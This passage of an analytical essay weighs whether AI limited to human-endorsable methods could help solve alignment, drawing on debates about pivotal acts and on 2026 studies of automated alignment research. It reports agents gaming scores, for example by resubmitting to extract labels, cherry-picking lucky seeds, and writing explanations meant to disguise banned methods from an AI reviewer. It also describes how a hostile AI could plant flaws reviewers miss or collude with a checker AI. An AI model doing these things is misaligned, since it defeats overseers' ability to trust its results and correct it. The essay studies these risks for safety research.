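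Yudkowsky supports the first premise by joking that a sponge is perfectly safe, but owning one doesn't prevent a rival laboratory from destroying the world six months later. His usual example of a pivotal act is using tiny machines to find and burn all the world's GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI. He uses it to illustrate a mild overestimate of how powerful an AI would have to be, and doesn't advocate doing it.

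He thinks nobody has found a weak pivotal act because none exists. He writes that releasing a language model on Twitter to improve public debate would be "cool" but wouldn't stop the rival laboratory. He adds that developers couldn't train an AI for a pivotal act by letting it practise, because the world would notice the first failed attempt to burn all the GPUs. The AI would instead have to apply what it had learned in safe settings to something much larger and more dangerous.

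The second premise is less strict than it looks. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, gave a version of the argument in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, where he wrote that researchers could take as much time as they needed if an AI performed a pivotal act or people found some other way to pause AI development. In this version, the world needs a pause, and a pivotal act is one way to get it.

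Eight members of DeepMind's alignment team made a similar distinction in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022). The need for a pivotal act was among the claims they disagreed with most. They agreed that somebody has to end the period of acute risk, but not that a small group has to do it with one dramatic move. One thought an understandable strategy on a human timescale would probably be enough.

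### Does ignorance today make a plan uncheckable?

Yudkowsky argues that people can't check an AI's plan for a pivotal act. If they already knew how to perform one, they could do it themselves. Since they can't, the AI must know something they don't, at least that a certain series of actions leads to the world they want. People therefore can't use their own knowledge to work out all the results of those actions.

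But people can know how to do something and still be unable to do it. By 1900, doctors had known how to prevent smallpox for about a century, yet the world didn't eradicate it until the late 1970s. The world had lacked vaccinators, vaccine that kept in hot climates, and cooperation between governments. A health service in 1900 with a million tireless assistants could have achieved far more using only methods that doctors of the time would have endorsed.

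Yudkowsky himself gives a reason of this kind. He writes that you can't solve the problem now because other actors who are roughly your equals don't want you to. The obstacle is a lack of power or agreement. New knowledge could overcome it, for example by making a secret weapon possible, but so could more labour or a successful negotiation.

The argument also treats people's knowledge as fixed. But if an AI tells people something they didn't know and they can confirm it, they can use it to judge the rest of the plan, much as Go players now use what they learned from programs to judge an opening.

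Finally, people sometimes need to check only one property of a plan, whereas Yudkowsky assumes that checking it means foreseeing all its effects. Suppose an AI reports a security flaw in a program. An engineer can reproduce the flaw, throw away the rest of the report and write the repair herself, without knowing how the AI found the flaw. The report can do little harm, because she uses only a fact she has confirmed.

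This doesn't work for a device that acts directly on a complicated world. Yudkowsky imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to people in the thirteenth century. They wouldn't see why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on physics they don't know. They could build it and feel the cold air, but they still wouldn't know whether the coolant was poisonous. Twentieth-century engineers made a subtler version of this mistake when they adopted chlorofluorocarbons as coolants around 1930, partly because they were neither very toxic nor very flammable. Scientists realised only in the 1970s that the gases could destroy the ozone layer.

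Yudkowsky seems right about machines that hunt down chips, but he hasn't shown that every way out of danger depends on something so hard to check. In the DeepMind discussion, one researcher rejected his claim because checking an answer is easier than producing it. Another response was that people who can't directly evaluate an output's consequences may be able to evaluate the reasoning behind it. Process-based supervision rests on that hope, and the team listed more work on process-based feedback as a possible implication.

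### The AI may choose what the checkers miss

Yudkowsky has a better argument, which doesn't depend on ignorance. He points out that if someone as clever as you were trying to fool you with a plan, you couldn't be sure you understood all its effects. People usually learn how good their checks are from honest mistakes, but a hostile AI would put its flaw wherever the check was weakest.

Suppose reviewers catch 95 per cent of the flaws in a certain kind of program. If an honest AI makes 100 mistakes, about five get through. But a hostile AI may need only one flaw to get through, and if it knows which flaws the reviewers miss, it can plant one of those, so the reviewers' high catch rate doesn't protect against this.

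Reviewers who catch 95 per cent of flaws are much safer if the AI doesn't know which flaws they miss, because each attempt to get one past them then has a 95 per cent chance of exposing the AI. If a catastrophe requires flaws in three systems, and separate teams check those systems in unrelated ways, all three flaws get through with probability $0.05^3$, or 1 in 8,000. This is a good reason to prefer many modest contributions to one enormous plan that people must accept or reject as a whole. The probability is higher if the teams share blind spots, as they probably do if they have the same training or rely on the same AI for help.

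An AI that checks another AI's work might also collude with it. Yudkowsky imagines one AI designing a tiny machine and another checking it. If both were advanced enough, the designer could credibly promise the checker half of what it gained, and the checker would let the design through. Christiano replied that realistic proposals don't need to rely on the AIs' incentives, because developers can keep training and searching until they find a system that raises compelling objections to other systems' proposals. He also suspects that such deals would only become possible much later, because early systems will be too messy to make reliable deals by reasoning about each other's code.

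Overseers have to allow for a hostile AI even if they train it with MONA. MONA doesn't reward multi-step schemes, which removes one reason to expect hostility. But Yudkowsky and Christiano agree that training an AI on a reward doesn't reliably make it want that reward. Christiano adds that a capable AI with quite different aims might still do well in training, because doing well preserves its influence. Limiting AI to methods humans can endorse may make a hostile one easier to catch, since training never rewarded it for strategies that nobody can follow, although training did reward it for looking good to its overseers.

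### Many contributions instead of one act

Christiano thinks aligned AI could shorten the dangerous period by advancing alignment research and demonstrating convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is. It could also use up what he calls "free energy", the opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively. For example, an unaligned AI would have fewer ways to gain power if aligned systems had already secured the vulnerable computers and taken over the most profitable work.

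Christiano also finds pivotal acts politically unrealistic. A company with enough force to restrict everyone's access to powerful computers could use the same force to dictate a new world order, and governments would correctly see this as a threat to their existence. He thinks ordinary influence on policy has a better chance, although he admits success would be unusual by historical standards.

Much of this work looks suitable for endorsable AI. Christiano expects developers to train early systems on small tasks with quick feedback, then combine their abilities in large projects that at first involve many humans. He answers Yudkowsky's point about practice by arguing that nobody needs to rehearse the whole project if the AI has practised the parts. This approach fits well with MONA, which also needs steps small enough to judge. But a series of sensible steps can add up to a bad project, so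 somebody has to judge the project as a whole.

Christiano's view depends heavily on timing. He expects that well before AI is catastrophically dangerous, it will help with alignment by generating ideas, finding problems in them and suggesting changes. He also expects its speed and low cost to matter before it understands much of the world better than people do. He originally wrote that such systems, while still worse than people in many ways, would make human contributions to alignment obsolete, but he retracted this after a commenter called it a high bar.

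He argues that verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain" of research and development. This is a fair answer to the claim that people can't check what they couldn't have invented, but a weaker one to the problem of a hostile AI, because people in most fields don't face colleagues who are secretly trying to destroy them.

Christiano concedes a lot here. In a footnote, he describes an AI that tampers with sensors in ways people couldn't recognise even if they examined its proposed actions for a very long time. He also describes bad actions that have no effects people can interpret for many years. He says most known training methods seem to "top out" at questions that humans could answer with a lot more computing power, which doesn't always seem good enough. This comes close to describing the endorsement limit.

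One commenter agreed with almost all of Christiano's list. Another had privately written a list of objections to *AGI Ruin* that overlapped with Christiano's in many places. Both lists questioned whether a pivotal act was the only way to prevent unaligned AI, and whether collusion would ruin attempts to use AI debaters as checkers. The overlap suggests Christiano's objections weren't peculiar to him, though people in a small field often share assumptions.

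Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so they may not have to solve it until it is too late. The commenter was more hopeful about commercial pressure, thinking some products might require companies to solve alignment earlier, since nobody can deploy a smart power grid that keeps doing unsafe things.

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, also dislikes the phrase "pivotal act". She prefers to speak of an "AI defense system" against unaligned AI, which could involve a lot of monitoring, research and security work instead of a single act. But she still thinks the system would need an aligned AI capable enough to be part of it, and she doubts that people could supervise such an AI by checking its reasoning in small pieces. A complicated informal argument may use ideas that a reader has to learn along the way and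 can't learn from one small piece. If she is right, overseers would have to judge some large steps as a whole, which would give a hostile AI more room to hide something.

### Keeping AI within the safety range

Carlsmith offers a simple model of how many contributions could add up to safety. A developer's "capability frontier" is the most powerful AI it has built or deployed so far. Its "safety range" runs up to the most powerful AI that it could build or deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range, and three "security factors" help with this:

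- *Safety progress* extends the range, for example through better control of an AI's motives or better defences in the world at large.
- *Risk evaluation* locates the frontier and the edge of the range, and forecasts where further development would lead.
- *Capability restraint* slows or stops development before the frontier leaves the range.

He compares this to exploring a dark cave with patches of toxic slime. Safety progress is a heat lamp that melts the slime, risk evaluation is a flashlight, and restraint is the ability to stand still until the way is clear.

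The three factors can partly make up for one another. If developers are willing to wait, endorsable AI can spend longer on safety research. If they can measure risk precisely, they can leave a smaller safety margin. But all of this fails if a competitor refuses to wait, so restraint by a single company isn't enough.

Carlsmith also distinguishes two acceptable outcomes. "Victory" means keeping control of AI and gaining the main benefits of superintelligence. "Costly non-failure" means keeping control but giving up some of those benefits. Endorsable AI might be good enough for costly non-failure but never good enough for victory.

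The chance of avoiding failure depends on how hard the alignment problem really is, which Carlsmith calls its "problem profile". In symbols,

$$P(\text{no failure})=\sum_k P(k)\,P(\text{no failure}\mid k)$$

where $k$ runs over the possible problem profiles. An invented example shows how much depends on the probabilities $P(k)$. Suppose endorsable AI makes no difference if alignment is easy or very hard, but helps a lot in between.

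| How hard alignment is | Success without endorsable AI | Success with it | Optimist's probability | Pessimist's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 95% | 40% | 2% |
| Moderately hard | 60% | 80% | 40% | 8% |
| Very hard | 5% | 5% | 20% | 90% |

Endorsable AI raises the overall chance of success from 63 to 71 per cent by the optimist's estimate, and from 11.2 to 12.8 per cent by the pessimist's. The optimist will call it one of the best projects available and the pessimist will say it doesn't solve the problem, even though they completely agree about what it can do in each case. Some of the dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky probably has this form. Christiano says that people mostly don't know how hard alignment is, and that worlds where it is easier offer a lot of hope of survival, while Yudkowsky is confident that alignment is very hard.

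Carlsmith thinks very hard cases are disturbingly plausible. He complains that many approaches seem to imply that "if the problem is hard, then our plan is to die", and he wants people to improve the odds in those cases too.

### Which tasks need insight?

Whether endorsable AI can do a task depends a lot on why people haven't done it already. The table gives a rough judgement for the main tasks. "Labour" means people know roughly what to do, but too few of them have the skills to do it. "Deployment" means a solution exists but isn't yet in use where it matters.

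| Task | How good the result has to be | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Align the next generation of AI | People can justifiably rely on it to help with the following one | Insight and labour |
| Build known safety measures into AI products | They work without damaging the product's other functions | Labour and deployment |
| Evaluate dangerous AI | Tests reveal the danger in time, even if the AI tries to hide it | Labour for testing abilities, insight for detecting hidden motives |
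| Secure computers and other infrastructure | Defenders close the important gaps before attackers use them | Labour and deployment |
| Help governments respond | Officials understand what is happening and can act in time | Labour and political agreement |
| Verify a slowdown | Each country can detect serious cheating by the others | Insight and deployment |
| Agree on a slowdown | Everyone who could build catastrophically dangerous AI complies | Political agreement |
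| Create enhanced human researchers | They are far more capable and keep human motives | Insight |
| Perform a pivotal act alone | It stops every dangerous project in the world | Insight |

Endorsable AI seems most useful where the obstacle is a shortage of labour. It could also help where new insights are needed, unless those insights would still look wrong or arbitrary to competent people after a good explanation. Nobody knows whether alignment requires insights that are this hard to endorse.

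Even alignment may need less new insight than outsiders assume, at least in the short term. Shah says his team has plenty of ideas and that implementing them is harder. A model like Google's Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, including speed, following instructions and working in many languages. A change that improves safety can unexpectedly make something else worse, so a company can make only a few such changes at a time. AI that tested those changes would help even if it never produced an original idea. However, Shah was describing the models of 2025, and he thinks catastrophic misalignment is plausible but not the default. Someone who expects much more capable systems to fail in new ways will think insight matters more.

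Shah is more worried about governance. He expects AI to speed up alignment research about as much as it speeds up capabilities research, provided that companies devote the computing power to alignment. Governance needs different skills, and the people who do it may not want to use AI, so governments could fall behind even if safety research keeps pace.

### From a pivotal act to a treaty

MIRI's recent proposals concentrate on political agreement. In 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that people can't just decide not to build AGI, because GPUs are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, though he allowed that a complete worldwide halt in both hardware and software would remove the deadline. MIRI is now asking for a worldwide halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out its plan to stop dangerous advances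 in AI until development can continue without the risk of catastrophe.

MIRI hasn't become more optimistic about the technology. In May 2026, MIRI (2026) repeated that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the same prediction in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to the book's *Resources for Chapter 11*, the chapter considers whether people could simply direct AI to solve alignment for them. As Carlsmith understands it, MIRI's leaders instead want a global pause and then enhanced human researchers, perhaps including digital emulations of human brains.

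This shift weakens the argument that the world needs AI that uses methods humans can't endorse to escape the danger. If a treaty could end the danger, or suspend it for long enough, then people could read and debate the decisive step before taking it. AI could help monitor compliance or design inspections, and experts could judge its proposals.

Some of the missing tools are technical. *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026) covers ideas for managing automated AI research, including better verification technology, more capable governments and preparations for international cooperation. In another issue, Clark reports that about 1,337 people, including senior staff at all the major Western AI laboratories, asked the US government to support work on such tools because they want to be able to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

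But tools don't produce agreement. Carlsmith points out that if governments could already impose a pause and mainly lack the political will, it isn't clear how much AI labour would help. People who want such policies also disagree about how to ask for them. According to Astral Codex Ten's review of the book, "incrementalists" think moderate language keeps academia, industry and government willing to listen, while MIRI thinks the public will respond better to an unambiguous warning.

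Endorsable AI could demonstrate the risk more clearly to both camps and answer objections better. An AI without that limit might persuade people more effectively, using methods they wouldn't accept if they understood them. But an AI that could persuade governments this way would already have much of the power that the treaty was supposed to keep from it.

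## What has AI achieved in alignment research, and did people understand it?

In 2026, AI agents beat human researchers on several alignment problems where a computer could score each attempt. (An agent here is a language model that can run programs, search the web and work for hours without help.) People could understand the methods the agents found, and would probably have approved many of them in advance. Agents did much worse on open research questions that had no score to improve.

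### Learning from a weaker teacher

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published one of these experiments in April 2026 as *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues). If AI became smarter than people, they would have to train it using judgements that are worse than its own. The experiment used a small version of this problem, in which a weak model stands in for the people and a stronger one for the superhuman AI.

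The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The weak model labelled the training examples, making many mistakes, and the strong model learned from those labels. The challenge was to find a training method that made the strong model better than its teacher. Wen and colleagues measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{P_{\text{student}}-P_{\text{teacher}}}{P_{\text{ceiling}}-P_{\text{teacher}}}$$

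Here $P_{\text{student}}$ is the strong model's performance after learning from the weak labels, $P_{\text{teacher}}$ is the weak model's performance, and $P_{\text{ceiling}}$ is the strong model's performance when it learns from correct labels instead. If the teacher gets 60 per cent right, the ceiling is 80 per cent and the student gets 75 per cent, the PGR is 0.75. (These figures are invented.)

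Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. They then gave the problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent got a different vague suggestion, such as reweighting the data. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments, shared findings and code, and sent predictions to a server that returned the PGR. After five more days and about 800 agent-hours, the agents reached 0.97. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

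The agents had advantages in this comparison. They could invent methods, while the two researchers tuned existing ones, and they worked for 800 hours, far more than two people work in a week. They could also submit as many attempts as they liked, so some of their score may come from picking attempts that happened to do well on that test.

Wen and colleagues also found during development that a fixed workflow made the agents perform worse. It pushed them into full training runs, whereas agents without a workflow first ran small tests of doubtful assumptions. In process-based supervision, overseers who insist on a fixed order of steps may therefore lose performance unnecessarily, since they could easily have endorsed a small preliminary test.

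### Would a researcher have approved the methods?

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail. The best, with a PGR of 0.93, uses the fact that a good judge gives the same verdict whichever reply comes first. It searches the strong model's internal activity for a signal that reverses when the two replies swap places, and gives more weight to the teacher's labels that agree with this signal. After some training on those labels, it makes small random changes to the model and moves the model towards the changes that make its answers more confident and less dependent on order. It repeats this process for a total of sixteen runs with different random starts and combines the results.

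A researcher could follow this reasoning before seeing the score, and would probably have approved an experiment. But she would have had good reason to doubt that the method would work, because a model that always preferred the longer reply would also be confident and unaffected by order. So she might have recognised the method as sensible without predicting that it would beat almost everything else.

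The table gives a rough judgement for the other four. The experiment didn't test what researchers would have thought of them beforehand.

| Method | What it does | PGR | Would a researcher have approved it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM Posterior | Estimates where the teacher tends to be wrong, then combines its labels with the strong model's own guesses | 0.78 | Probably, because it uses standard statistics |
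| Overlap Density | Keeps half the examples, favouring those whose labels match the labels of examples the strong model treats as similar | 0.75 | Perhaps as an experiment, though it also favours a particular level of doubt in the teacher, which looks arbitrary |
| MDL Curriculum | Trains first on the labels the teacher is most confident about, then more gently on all of them | 0.68 | Yes |
| Epiplexity | Measures how much the model learns from each example and trusts the labels less where it learns little | 0.62 | Probably, after an explanation |

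MDL Curriculum is quite ordinary, yet it closed about three fifths of the gap between the researchers' 0.23 and the agents' 0.97. So on this problem, methods that are easy to endorse were enough for most of the improvement. But overseers might not have been able to pick them out without seeing scores. Wen and colleagues note that many ideas that sound principled don't work.

### Was this already "alien science"?

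Wen and colleagues write that the agents' ideas "remain understandable to humans" for now, though they do so under the heading "Alien science". In their case studies, they call most of the ideas intuitive and simple but certain ones alien, such as Overlap Density. They spent far less time understanding and verifying the methods than they would have needed to come up with them.

These statements are consistent if an alien idea is one that people wouldn't have thought of but can still understand. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for a wider audience, supports this reading, since it says the company can still interpret what the agents did and why. Wen and colleagues expect later systems to produce science that people can't follow if developers optimise only for outcomes, and they suggest training agents to be legible.

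The experiment therefore shows agents finding ideas that people had not thought of but could recognise. It is less clear whether overseers would have rewarded the right ideas, because the paper also reports that the agents succeeded in many directions the researchers had expected to fail. Overseers who scored each idea by its chance of success would have marked those down. They could have approved many of them if they had instead asked whether each idea was worth testing, since a test that costs a few dollars is often worth running even when the idea is unlikely to work.

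### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also cheated in ways that none of the authors had predicted:

- On a task about mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher.
- On a task that asked whether pieces of code were correct, agents ran the code to find out.
- Agents changed one prediction at a time and resubmitted, which revealed the correct label whenever the score moved. They did this for the five examples they were least sure about.
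- One agent tried many random starts, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next generation.

Wen and colleagues patched the environment, but the agents found new hacks. Only very strict limits on the number of submissions helped. Anthropic detected and disqualified the entries that used hacks.

An overseer reading the plans would have refused to let an agent extract the correct labels, because that plan is obviously cheating once described. She might have let an agent run the code, since that is a sensible way to find out whether code works and was cheating here only because the purpose was to learn from a weak teacher. Picking random starts that happened to score well would be harder to stop, because each step looks like ordinary tuning. Requiring her endorsement would probably have stopped some of these hacks earlier than scoring the results did, but only if she understood what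 the experiment was for.

### Did the methods work elsewhere?

Wen and colleagues also tried two of the methods on mathematics and coding tasks, adjusting only their settings. The agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human baseline, so luck on one test can't explain most of its success. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on coding, where it relied too much on the strong model's poor initial guesses.

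The researchers tried one of the agents' methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems. Performance improved by only half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls the method the agents' most effective, but the technical report identifies it as EM Posterior, which had scored 0.78 and was not the best. The trial therefore doesn't show how the best method would have done.

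Because the researchers understood EM Posterior, they could suggest why it failed. The method needs the strong model to have a reasonably clear preference between replies, and the preferences they measured in Sonnet 4 were too weak to correct the labels. They suspect a better way of asking the model for its preferences would help. They would have had much less idea what to try next if they had known only that the method scored well on a small model.

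### Ten failures and 28 researchers

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published a second Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They had agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help). For each behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 proposed methods for training a small model. Each method got about half an hour on one chip, and the search lasted up to 48 hours.

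Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For benchmark $b$, the score was the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that the method closed:

$$c_b=\frac{\text{score}_b-\text{baseline}_b}{1-\text{baseline}_b}$$

The baseline is the model's score before training. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if a method leaves even one benchmark unimproved. This matters because improvements on one benchmark often don't carry over to others. When agents optimised a single benchmark for prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material a model reads), their best method closed 71 per cent of the gap there. It closed 2 per cent of the gap on one related benchmark and widened the gap by 12 per cent on another.

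The researchers also kept one benchmark hidden from the agents, rejected methods that clearly damaged general abilities, and used Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents conversations to provoke bad behaviour. According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap. They improved scores on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures and still worked on larger models. They probably also made the models worse at following instructions, since scores for this fell in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 points in five of them. The researchers accepted these drops because they were within the margin of error.

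For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety proposed 30 training methods for seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. For three of the failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the tests of general ability.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents tried about 150 methods for each failure, and the study reports the best one. Even if all 150 had been equally good, random variation would have put the top score more than two and a half standard deviations above the average. The size of the agents' lead also depends on which human result is used. For deception, Anthropic's chart shows the agents closing 85 per cent of the gap and people closing 20 per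 cent, but the human figure is an average over six researchers' proposals. The agents' best method was 20 per cent better than the best human one.

Anthropic interprets the result as supporting a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, AI searches for promising methods and people refine those methods. Another version of the study has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), and calls the human ideas "one-shot".

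The human results also matter for limiting AI to methods humans can endorse. Many of the ideas these researchers thought would work scored zero, although the scoring was harsh. Expert judgement without experimental feedback seems to be a fairly weak guide, even on well-studied problems.

### A method that a person also proposed

The winning method for reducing deception is easy to judge because it uses the same basic idea as the best human method. A small model can correctly name Canberra as the capital of Australia. But if a user offers a tip for a different answer, or a document lists Sydney as the capital, the model may give the wrong answer. Both methods first get the model's answer without any pressure, then train it to give the same answer under pressure.

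The agents' version added pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. The model had to learn to correct only the false one, so it couldn't succeed by contradicting everything. A researcher would almost certainly have approved this in advance, because another researcher proposed nearly the same thing. The agents' advantage was that they could try many variations.

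The methods for sycophancy were also familiar. In 98 per cent of them, the agents trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which is a published technique. The winning version improved those answers by first shifting the model's internal activity away from sycophancy.

When Chen and colleagues allowed only methods that an AI judge rated as surprising, the more surprising method for reducing power seeking did much better in the Petri audit than the ordinary one. On sycophancy, the more surprising method did worse than the ordinary one and barely improved on the untrained model. A system that avoided every unexpected idea would therefore miss some good ones. Limiting AI to methods people can endorse doesn't require this, because people can approve a surprising method if its explanation makes sense.

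Chen and colleagues collected nearly everything needed to test this. Before training each method, an agent had to write a "mini-paper" explaining how the method worked and why it might help, and it couldn't change the explanation after seeing the result. Experts could read a sample of these mini-papers and choose the most promising methods without seeing the scores. Comparing their choices with the agents' best-performing methods would show roughly how much performance this kind of research would lose if it used only methods humans endorse.

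Giving up the very highest scores may not matter much. In audits for deception, a method from the middle of the ranking did about as well as the top-ranked one. For prompt injection, the middle method improved on the untrained model by 6.2 points, compared with 6.6 for the top-ranked method. Chen and colleagues treat this as an open question because they audited only four methods for each failure.

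### When explanations are misleading

A monitor found attempted cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4 per cent. Most of these agents resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. But in eight cases, an agent wrote an explanation meant to disguise a banned method from the AI that reviewed proposals. None of the eight methods ranked in the top three for the failure it was meant to fix. A reviewer who reads only the explanation can miss this kind of cheating, so the study's monitors also read the code.

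People can prevent a hack much more easily if they foresee it. In a larger, week-long experiment, the highest-scoring attempt earned 48 points, while the best accepted attempt earned 22. The 48-point model had partly learned to look safe by refusing harmless requests. Chen and colleagues had expected this and already set a limit on such refusals.

They also tried something closer to the staged transition described earlier, in which each generation of AI helps to align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. The winning dataset had about 2,400 examples built from simple templates and public datasets, few enough for one person to read. Nobody yet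 knows whether the improvement would survive a lot more reinforcement learning, or how the model would behave in ways the audit didn't measure.

### Two papers that their reviewers rejected

Both Anthropic studies gave agents a number to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) instead gave agents research questions from two unpublished, human-written papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was whether developers can separate and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers.

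The agents, which ran Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 for model usage, plus computing power for experiments. They did all the engineering, including reviewing the literature, fixing faults in rented machines and running hundreds of experiments. But the researchers scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents produced only a few minor findings of interest.

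The agents produced no winning method for people to endorse, but the researchers liked how the projects began, with hypotheses that resembled the researchers' own early ideas. The agents then abandoned these hypotheses after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the drafts, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the project. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

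A competent supervisor could have recognised these mistakes at the time, without knowing the final result. For example, she could have seen that one small test was a poor reason to drop a promising hypothesis. The agents failed because they lacked ordinary good judgement, not because they needed methods that people can't understand. Approval from experienced researchers might be able to teach that judgement. Training on outcomes would be harder here, since each outcome took six days to produce and needed an expert review to score.

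Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The team discloses that some of its core members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. When they repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol, it made many of the same mistakes, although it found more realistic data. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had limited the model's ability to do frontier AI research.

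### Do agents use unfamiliar methods?

Other recent tests also suggest that agents mostly work in familiar ways. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) covers 252 solutions to problems in AI development, each the best of a model's three attempts. Most combined established techniques. Sixteen exploited shortcuts in the scoring, while at most three were novel, and even those used familiar parts in an unexpected way. Allowing only methods that overseers could endorse would probably have prevented more cheating than discovery.

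Agents also seem limited when they choose the research question. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents wrote five papers on questions they had chosen. AI reviewers rated the papers as acceptable or borderline for a workshop but below the standard of a main conference, and gave them low marks for novelty. Nobody compared these ratings with human decisions. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites evidence that research agents explore a narrower range of questions than people do.

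The survey also describes a test of how well experts judge ideas in advance. Experts rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than those of human researchers, though less feasible. When experts carried out the ideas, the model's advantage disappeared and reviewers preferred the finished human projects. The test used models from 2024 and 2025, but it is a good reason not to assume that approval before an experiment predicts its result.

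### Could a system trained only on endorsable steps do the same?

An endorsable system could still learn from experiments. In both Anthropic studies, the agents used scores to decide what to try next, but the scores didn't retrain them. MONA likewise lets an agent run an experiment, read the result and propose another step, as long as overseers don't use the result to reward the step that led to it. People could sensibly endorse a plan to try 150 variations and keep the best, but they would still need hidden tests, because picking the highest score favours lucky and dishonest methods however the agent was trained.

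Such a system might lack skill. The Claude agents had abilities from their earlier training, which probably included a lot of reward for outcomes, such as knowing which experiment to run, when to stop and how to find a bug. People may understand every method an agent proposes without understanding how it chose that method from thousands of others. The studies therefore show that endorsable methods can produce good results on these problems, but not that training on endorsable steps would produce an agent able to find those methods.

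Researchers could test this by training two copies of the same model to do research, one with MONA and one on final scores, and then giving both the weak-to-strong problem. If the MONA copy came close to 0.97, that would be strong evidence that the limit only slightly reduces performance on problems of this kind. The experiment would provide less evidence about research tasks that have no score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that alignment involves many such tasks and that human judgement of them is systematically flawed.

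## Can people judge alignment research they could not have done?

Researchers have no metric for scoring answers to some of the most important questions in alignment, such as what goals a system has, whether an argument for its safety holds, and whether a method that works today will still work on a far stronger system. The decisive test would be to give the stronger system a real chance to do serious harm, which would be reckless. So people have to judge much of this research by reading and thinking about it. They seem to do this fairly well when experiments can expose a mistake, but they are much less reliable otherwise, and leading experts often reject one another's conclusions.

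### The case for delegation

In *Alignment MVP* (2022), Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, suggested that people might only need to build a "minimal viable product", an AI aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable AI, rather than solve the whole alignment problem themselves. It wouldn't have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try more ideas in parallel. It also wouldn't need access to the open internet, and it wouldn't have to share everything it knew as long as it sometimes offered something helpful.

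Leike finds it much easier to tell whether an alignment idea is promising than to come up with one, and he asks how good the best of a million ideas from a future language model would be. He argues that if people can't recognise a good proposal even with AI assistance, they won't recognise one that a human wrote either, so leaving the work to human researchers doesn't avoid the problem.

This is a good argument, but human proposals may still be easier to judge. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a forum thread about Leike's post, pointed out that choosing strategies that look promising to a reviewer also favours strategies that fool the reviewer. A commenter in the LessWrong thread on the same post considered whether people judge proposals more reliably when humans wrote them to solve the problem than when a slightly superhuman model wrote them to get the highest score.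 People can also trust a researcher more if that researcher has been right about other things.

Ought's argument for judging steps when outcomes come too late also supports delegation. If developers train only on outcomes, AI may become good at tasks with quick results, such as persuading someone in a brief conversation, long before it becomes good at working out what is true. Archaeologists already judge steps when they date the earliest stone tools, because they never observe the right answer. They trust the date because they can estimate the age of the surrounding sediment from minerals that recorded the Earth's magnetic field.

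However, archaeologists can rely on that step because other scientists have repeatedly tested the physics behind it. Few steps in alignment research have such a record. For example, reviewers can easily understand the step "this model was honest in our tests, so a much smarter version will be honest too", but nobody has checked whether inferences like it hold for AI far smarter than people.

### A client who can't tell

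John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argues in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) that people can't reliably outsource a problem they don't understand. He begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some of them in green ink. The expert tries to explain that nobody can do this, but the client concludes that it is possible in principle. Wentworth expects people who outsource alignment research to an AI to be like the client.

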